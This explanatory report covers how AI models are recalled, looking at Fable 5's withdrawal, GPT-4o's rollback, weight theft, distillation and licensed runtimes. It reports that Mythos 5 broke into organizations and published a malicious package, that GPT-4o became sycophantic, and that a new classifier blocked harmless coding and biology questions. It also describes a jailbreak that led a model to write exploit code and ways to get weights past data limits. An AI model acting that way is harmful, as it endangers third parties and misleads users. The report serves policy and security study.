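Destruction is the only permanent form of shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues call it decommissioning, and it can mean deleting the data or physically destroying the equipment. A developer that takes a model off the market can still reverse that decision.

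Two invented scenarios in the paper show how a developer might choose. In the first, a company raises its limit on the prompts customers can send per hour. This makes AI agents much more useful, and some people use them to destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical fields, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits.

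In the second scenario, someone leaks the weights of an AI model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on a rival company's more capable hosted model. The hosted model begins giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies, and its developer can't fix the filters fast enough. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model for everyone, though it can't withdraw the leaked one.

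Developers have to do most of the work in these scenarios beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues want them to decide what will trigger each measure and who can order it, arrange fallbacks for customers who depend on the model, and use contracts that let them restrict it. Amazon had no such contract term when it deleted *1984*, which is partly why its customers had grounds to sue.

They also expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw models over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it produced fabricated information. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products depend on could break them and drive their makers to a competitor.

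### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to defend computer systems.

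Some of the partial measures were in place from the start. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened Fable 5's conversations and blocked potentially harmful requests, mainly about cyberattacks. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of these requests instead. Anthropic wrote at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also kept customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. GitHub (2026) warned Copilot customers about this because no such records were kept for the other Claude models it offered.

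Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do the same. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon was also one of the partners that sold access to Fable 5.

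Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, and a US official confirmed this. The legal basis for the directive was contested.

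The directive required what O'Brien and colleagues would call a restriction on users, and Anthropic didn't have to cut off Americans. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic might have had to check more than its own account holders. As National Law Review points out, a company's foreign employees might use the model indirectly, through an internal tool that sends it requests. Anthropic would then have had to know the nationality of people who had no account with it, whereas shutting the model down for everyone required no information about users.

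An AI developer could collect this information in advance, much as Google is doing with the makers of Android apps. But it would have to check its users, who far outnumber app makers, and rely on its business customers to check their own staff. Until it has the information, it can carry out a broad recall more easily than a narrow one.

### How quickly access ended

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page, which it otherwise uses to report technical faults. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice, gives the time as 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. IsDown, another outage tracker, shows that this is Universal Time, so the notice appeared at 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived.

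AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later, stating that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry also lost the model, that sessions in progress began to fail, and that new requests quietly fell back to another model.

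These are the times of the companies' announcements, and access may have ended somewhat earlier or later. Still, going by the announcements, the whole withdrawal took place within a single evening. Amazon's deletion of *1984* took at least four days and involved fewer than 2,000 Kindles. Anthropic described its model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though presumably far fewer had used it by then.

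The government may have wanted the model withdrawn faster. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to pull it. If that period began when the directive arrived, it ended at 6:51 p.m., two hours before the status notice. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls, so the company may have had some warning that a withdrawal was possible.

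The older models stayed available, so customers could switch to them. IsDown lists a rise in errors on Opus 4.8 about an hour and a quarter after the suspension notice. Customers switching from Fable 5 might have overloaded it, but Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week. A developer that withdraws a popular model needs spare capacity for the replacement. It can usually get some by reassigning the machines that ran the withdrawn model, although loading a different model onto them takes time.

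### The return of Fable 5 with a new classifier

On 26 June, with the government's approval, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a short list of known American organizations. O'Brien and colleagues describe this kind of approved list. Limiting access to these organizations avoided the difficulty that had led Anthropic to cut off all users two weeks earlier.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* lists the suspension as a 19-day incident, the longest in a year when a typical incident lasted five hours.

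Partners restored the model at different times. GitHub announced its return to Copilot on 1 July, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026), and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a trial on AWS dated the same day. A Google Cloud forum post still described the model as "returning soon". *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers of all three big cloud companies regained access soon after 1 July.

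The quick return implies that Anthropic had kept the weights, since training a replacement from scratch would have taken far longer than a day. Fable 5 was still on sale later in the year alongside two newer versions, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

The version customers got back had a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

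Anthropic also says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This happens because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more programmers who are only fixing their own software. Anthropic had already made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model.

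When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users receive a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Careful wording doesn't always prevent a block because, according to an Anthropic help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the endpoint returns a refusal as a successful response and marks the refusal inside it, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as an ordinary answer.

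Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with more restrictions on coding and blocks on basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. They could not go back to the version they had used in June. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept the old version. That option would have been as valuable to anyone who wanted to keep using the jailbreak as to an honest programmer.

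Anthropic has since proposed a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. This promise would supply the triggers O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to set in advance.

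### OpenAI's rollback and its internal pause

A developer can also withdraw one version of a model and restore an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI described its response in an account published on 2 May. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the standing instructions that the model received with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

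The rollback took longer than the withdrawal of Fable 5, probably because OpenAI had to keep answering everyone while it changed the model. A developer only has to change a rule to refuse requests, but it needs enough machines running the substitute to replace a model. Users kept their service throughout and didn't have to install anything. A rollback is possible only if the developer has kept the older version in working order.

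OpenAI lost more time before it acted. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good. Being able to roll back a model in a day is of limited use if the developer takes a month to recognize the problem.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work on tasks over long periods. Pausing a model inside the company is easier than withdrawing it from the market, because no customers rely on it and no partners have to cooperate. But a pause only recalls access to the model. If the model has spent hours sending messages or changing files, pausing it prevents further actions but doesn't reverse the earlier ones.

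### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

Google's removal of Gemma in November 2025 looked like these withdrawals but achieved far less. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, which people could also try in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google responded that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions, and took it off AI Studio.

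People who had used Gemma only through that website lost access to it there. But Google kept the model available to developers through an endpoint, and anyone could still download the weights from Hugging Face. A copy on someone's own computer would have kept giving the same false answer about the senator.

Google said it wanted to stop people from mistaking Gemma for a consumer product. Closing the website may have been enough for that, because most people with a casual question won't download a model and set it up. But closing the website would have failed as a recall of the model, for the same reason that Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 failed.

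Galactica's withdrawal was partly like Gemma's. O'Brien and colleagues count it as a shutdown, but Meta took down only the public demonstration, and researchers could still get the weights. News that a company has "pulled" a model can therefore mean either that nobody can use it or that one website has closed.

### Fable 5 and the conditions for a recall

Fable 5 met the first two conditions, a connection to every copy and a device that carries out the command, because customers had no copies of the weights and the model ran on machines that belonged to Anthropic or its partners. Customers who objected could not interfere with those machines.

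The formula for surviving copies can be adapted by making N the number of accounts with access. No account holder has the weights, so e, the share of copies already outside the platform, is zero, and m is the share of accounts not yet cut off. If the companies' notices were accurate, m fell from 100% to about zero on the evening of 12 June. Closing AI Studio changed neither e nor m among people who had already downloaded Gemma.

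Withdrawing a model is a little more complicated when partners also host it. AWS revoked access because Anthropic asked it to, and it also had a government directive to consider. A slow or unwilling partner could have kept the model running for its own customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to take particular care when partners have access to the weights.

A recall also needs someone who is entitled to order it and willing to do so. Anthropic complied with the directive, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it disputed that a narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model". The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model in hours, but because Anthropic acted under a legal order, it is poor evidence that a developer would do so voluntarily. OpenAI did act voluntarily with GPT-4o, but it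 had a similar model ready and little reason to defend the faulty one.

Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, about as long as Galactica was available, so its customers had had little time to build products around it. The reluctance predicted by O'Brien and colleagues would be greater for a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year, and none of these cases tests that.

The remaining condition is that the content must be useless outside the platform. The model's answers didn't meet it. Any program that Fable 5 wrote between 9 and 12 June kept working, and anyone who had learned of a software flaw from it still knew about the flaw. Anthropic couldn't take back the answers, but the 30 days of stored conversations could help it find out who had used the jailbreak and what they had obtained. The model itself remained recallable only as long as no one outside Anthropic and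 its partners had the weights.

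## How a hosted model's weights or abilities reach others

If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights before June 2026, Anthropic's withdrawal would have cut off its customers and left the thief's copy running.

A hosted model's abilities can also spread while its weights stay secret. A competitor can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation, or reach the same level through its own research. A program the model has published keeps running after the model is gone.

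The table ranks these routes by what they put out of the developer's reach, with the most serious loss first.

| What the developer can no longer recall | How it got out | What a withdrawal still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The exact weights, and the whole ability with them | Theft, or a leak by someone with access | Cuts off customers, but not whoever holds the copy |
| The ability, wholly or in part | Distillation, or a rival's own research | Stops further copying of answers |
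| The consequences of earlier use | Code, messages and other results the model has already produced | Prevents new ones from the same model |

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run such a model. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights.

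Safeguards would not delay the thief for long. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. The classifiers that screen Fable 5's conversations are separate systems, so a thief with the weights could run the model without them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop:

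- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

At level 3, the developer gives few people access to the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds isolated storage and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

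### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. RAND puts the weights of the biggest models in the terabytes. If the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, 1 terabyte of weights takes 100 days to leave. Ordinary answers are text, at roughly four bytes a token, so a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second (an invented figure) sends about 3.5 gigabytes a day, which is within the limit.

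A thief could shorten the 100 days by compressing the weights first. A third party compressed WizardLM-2 from 282 gigabytes to about 80, and at that ratio 1 terabyte of weights would take 28 days to send. If the limit applies to each server separately, a thief who controls 100 servers could also send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in one day. The developer therefore has to limit the traffic from the whole facility, which is harder when the facility serves millions of customers.

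The limit also doesn't stop someone who carries out a disk or finds a copy in a less protected place. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Even a 100-day delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. RAND warns that most intrusions by the best-organized hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

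Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. But outsiders can't easily tell which of RAND's levels a developer has reached. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk warned before giving her own estimate that this is "not publicly stated anywhere".

It is just as hard to tell from public information whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The people who leaked them had apparently received the files legitimately or from someone who had. But several national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of confirmed thefts would therefore be weak evidence that none has happened.

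### Leaks by people with access

RAND's two cases were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files as a torrent, a download in which users get pieces of the files from one another instead of from a central server.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the files. As with WizardLM-2, the requests could not remove copies people had already downloaded. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

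The Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral had watermarked that version, which could help it trace the source. Mensch suggested that whoever had posted the files should credit Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove them.

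In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders. A developer that sells only the model's answers avoids this, but its employees and hosting partners may still have access to the weights, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who do.

### How distillation works

Distillation does not require access to the weights. The developer of the new model (the student) sends a large number of prompts to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer then discards the poor answers and trains the student to produce the rest.

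A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. During training, the student receives a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and a program checks the probability p that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The program records an error of −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 10% and about 0.1 when p is 90%. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for every token in the collected answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on similar prompts outside the training data.

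Some endpoints also return the probabilities of alternative tokens that the teacher did not write, which give the student more to learn from. The intermediate reasoning steps that a teacher writes before an answer do the same. The student's developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

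A limit on outbound data does not prevent distillation, because the answers used for training leave through the endpoint like any others. The developer has to notice that a customer is collecting training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest distillation.

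### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. TechInformed reported that none of them had yet responded publicly.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. O'Brien and colleagues list cutting off a particular user among the partial measures, but this does little to stop a customer who can return through thousands of other accounts.

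The alleged copying had grown by September. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered activity up to August, included accusations against seven Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed the largest operation to Alibaba. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the operation involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million on the busiest day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

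Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as those of its chatbot Kimi, and then training on them. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes one case of nearly 300,000 such requests sent through 5,380 fake accounts. This would have given Moonshot prompts from real users, which are probably more varied than prompts written to collect training data.

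American officials made similar accusations. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Moonshot had released a new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. According to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers soon pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

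In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, including Z.AI, which co-wrote the risk framework for open-weight models described earlier, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

At least one claim in the agencies' account can't be right as written, because the dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3.

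China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

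The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive for K3. Because Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, it had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when K3 came out. That is probably too short to build a very large model around Fable 5's answers, but it may be long enough to collect examples for the final stage of training, when developers fine-tune a model that already works.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from internet addresses, payment and account data, and in some cases information from industry partners. Outsiders mostly can't see this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Still, OpenAI reported on 30 September that it too had been targeted, in a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to people at Moonshot.

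### How much ability the copying transfers

The accusers count exchanges, which measure how much text the student's developer collected, not how much the student improved. Measuring the improvement would require comparing the same student trained with and without the teacher's answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run, but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The February accusations fit this conclusion, since Anthropic described prompts aimed mainly at coding, reasoning and using software tools.

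K3's test results are also consistent with partial copying. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but remained behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own research could have produced the same results. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That suggests K3's training data included text written by Claude, but Moonshot might have collected some of it from the public web.

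Withdrawing the teacher model doesn't affect the student, because the student has its own weights and its developer keeps the teacher's saved answers. Even a quick withdrawal may come too late. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

If the student's developer publishes its weights, as Moonshot promised to do with K3 on 27 July, neither company can recall the copied skills. Anthropic adds that a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

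Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. At the peak rate attributed to Alibaba, two hours is enough for about 250,000 exchanges, more than DeepSeek's alleged total in February. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to distill, though International Business Times UK notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. Since a developer can protect only its own models, a rival can still distill other developers' strong models.

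NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, so that the data is less useful. A developer that suspects the wrong customer would then sell an honest user worse answers without telling them.

### Rivals that catch up

A rival may reach the same ability without copying anything. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, so on that estimate anyone with suitable hardware could have had a model of about the same general strength by around 9 October, even if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 permanently.

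The four-month figure includes whatever open-weight developers gained through distillation, so it doesn't measure independent research alone. It may also be wrong for a particular skill. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and a rival could match it on general tests well before matching it at that skill.

Rivals can also catch up faster when research methods leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can pass to a competitor in a brief conversation. A limit on outbound data that keeps terabytes of weights from leaving would not stop a researcher from explaining a training method.

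The order to withdraw Fable 5 shows that a recall may achieve little when other models have the same ability. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities and the exploit from Amazon's jailbreak report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce it, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

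Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is an open-weight model. A government could have ordered American companies to withdraw the other seven models, but people who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 would have kept it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 therefore left this ability available to anyone willing to switch models.

Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had a reason to present the jailbreak as minor. It also has not described how much help the other models received, and a known flaw is easier to find if the prompt points to the right code. The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could have matched Fable 5 if someone had found a broader jailbreak that gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

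Open-weight models were also easy to find and widely used. In July 2026, the top five models by weekly use on OpenRouter, the marketplace that still listed WizardLM-2, were all open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

### What a model has already done

A developer that keeps its weights secure and stays ahead of every rival may still be unable to undo what its model has done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code, and the package had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

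Switching off Mythos 5 would not have removed the package from any of those systems, and neither would delisting it from PyPI. Google could erase DroidDream from phones because it had a connection to each of them. A model's developer usually has no such connection to the machines where its model's code ends up, so the machines' owners have to find and remove the code themselves. That is manageable with 15 systems but would be much harder if thousands of other programs depended on the package.

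Stolen information is even harder to get back. CyberScoop describes a break-in linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters in which AI agents did nearly all the work. In about 34 hours, the attackers obtained more than 2,100 access tokens (digital passes to accounts on Microsoft's cloud) belonging to more than 40 organizations. Banning the attackers would stop them from using the developer's model for another break-in, but the developer can't revoke the stolen tokens, which work until they expire or someone else revokes them. Even then, the attackers keep any data they have already copied.

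## Running licensed models on customers' hardware

Some organizations can't send their work to an AI developer's servers. A bank may have to keep its customers' records under its own control, and a nuclear weapons laboratory does secret work on networks that don't connect to the internet. These organizations could download an open-weight model. Some want a closed model instead, but its developer doesn't want to give them the weights.

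A licensed runtime is software that runs a model on the customer's hardware while keeping the weights encrypted and under license. The customer's questions and the model's answers stay on the premises, but the developer controls the decryption key and can in principle recall the model by refusing to renew the license.

Licensing a model, unlike hosting it, puts a complete copy of the weights on each customer's hardware. A recall works only as long as no customer can extract a decrypted copy.

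### From encrypted file to working model

Encrypting the model file isn't enough to keep the weights secret, because a computer has to decrypt them before it can use them, and the owner of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. A licensed runtime therefore decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. In this approach, called confidential computing, the processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to the memory chips and stops the operating system from reading it.

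A large model also needs this protection on its GPUs, the chips that do most of its calculations. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a blueprint from the leading maker of these chips, combines protected GPUs with protected main processors. Together with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it describes roughly these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the software that will run them. It also writes a policy that sets the conditions for releasing the key.
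2. The customer starts the software in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated inside the trusted execution environment.
3. A verification server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. The machine returns a signed report that contains this number and describes its processors, its settings and the software it has loaded.
4. The server checks the signatures and compares the report with the values the developer has approved.
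5. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection into the protected memory.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and begins answering requests.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. The random number prevents a customer from reusing an old report. The signature proves that the report came from a genuine chip, because NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and no software can read that key. If a customer rewrote the software to save the decrypted weights to disk, the report would no longer match, and the key server would not release the decryption key.

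None of this yet makes the model recallable. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", so a machine that already has its key could keep running the model until someone restarts it. To be able to recall the model, the developer has to add a license lease, which makes the software erase the key and stop unless a server renews its permission. The customer can't remove this rule, because the altered software would fail attestation.

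The developer also has to decide where to put the key server. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the developer loads its keys into a key manager on the customer's premises. This suits a customer that doesn't want to depend on outsiders, but it means the developer can't withhold keys by switching off its own server. To cut off access, the developer has to write an expiry date into the release policy beforehand or keep some way of changing that policy.

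NVIDIA also says the blueprint doesn't cover flaws in the approved software. Attestation confirms that a machine is running that software, but a flaw in it could let a user extract the weights. The blueprint also doesn't prevent the customer from refusing to run the software or shutting it down at any time. This doesn't weaken a recall, since the developer would want the model stopped.

### How long the lease should last

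Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and each machine renews it every 12. A machine then always has between 12 and 24 hours left on its lease. If the developer stops renewing leases at noon on Monday, the recall will be complete within 24 hours. A machine that renewed just before noon will work until noon on Tuesday, and one that was about to renew will stop at midnight on Monday.

The same 12 hours protect customers if the developer's server breaks down. Even a machine that was about to renew can keep running for 12 hours, so a shorter outage stops none of them, provided they keep trying to connect. With 1,000 machines and evenly spread renewal times, an 18-hour outage would stop about 500, and a 24-hour outage would stop them all.

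If a lease lasts L hours and is renewed every r hours, a recall takes at most L hours, and an outage shorter than L − r hours doesn't interrupt any customer's use. The table gives these limits for other leases.

| Length of lease | Renewal | Recall complete within | Outages that stop nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | Under 12 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | Under 23 hours |
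| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | Under 6 days |
| 30 days | Every 10 days | 30 days | Under 20 days |
| 1 year | Every 11 months | 1 year | Under a month |
| No expiry | None | Never | Any |

More frequent renewals give customers more protection against outages without slowing the recall. But L − r can't exceed L, so a developer that wants its customers' models to keep running through a week-long outage must accept that a recall may take more than a week. The machine loses contact with the server in the same way whether the server has broken or the customer has unplugged the network cable to avoid a recall, so it has to treat both cases alike.

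The developer can usually stop a model before its lease expires by sending a signed stop order. If the software checks in every hour and stops the model as soon as it receives an order, machines that stay connected will stop within an hour. A customer who blocks the order can run the model only until the lease expires.

The software could stop the customer from turning back the clock by counting time on a protected counter in the processor and keeping the decryption key only in protected memory. A restart would reset the counter but also erase the key, so the machine would have to get a new one.

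Someone could bring a signed lease renewal on a disk to a fully disconnected site, but the lease would have to last longer than the time between visits. If a courier comes every three months and the developer allows one month for delays, a recall can take four months. Without a lease, the developer has to rely on a contract or collect the machine.

### Gemini on customers' servers

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, in a connected version and an air-gapped one. It released both in August 2025, the connected version as a preview. SC Media listed three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI among the early customers.

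According to Google Cloud, a customer using the connected version must buy a specific Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The server has to stay in contact with Google, which keeps checking its state through a "heartbeat". If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that contain the model shut down until the heartbeat resumes.

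Google can therefore almost certainly revoke this version within about half an hour by no longer accepting the heartbeat. Its documentation presents the heartbeat as a security check and doesn't mention recalls. The short lease makes the model less reliable for customers, because a network fault of 31 minutes stops it even if the server in their own building is working. The release that Google Cloud describes supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google was already offering for customers' premises in August 2025. Google may not have taken the same risk with its newest models.

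Google has much less control over the air-gapped version. The American company Cirrascale announced in April 2026 that it would install Gemini on isolated servers, either in its own data centers or at customers' sites. "Google doesn't own this hardware," Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He said the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server shuts down, records the violation and won't work again until it is returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

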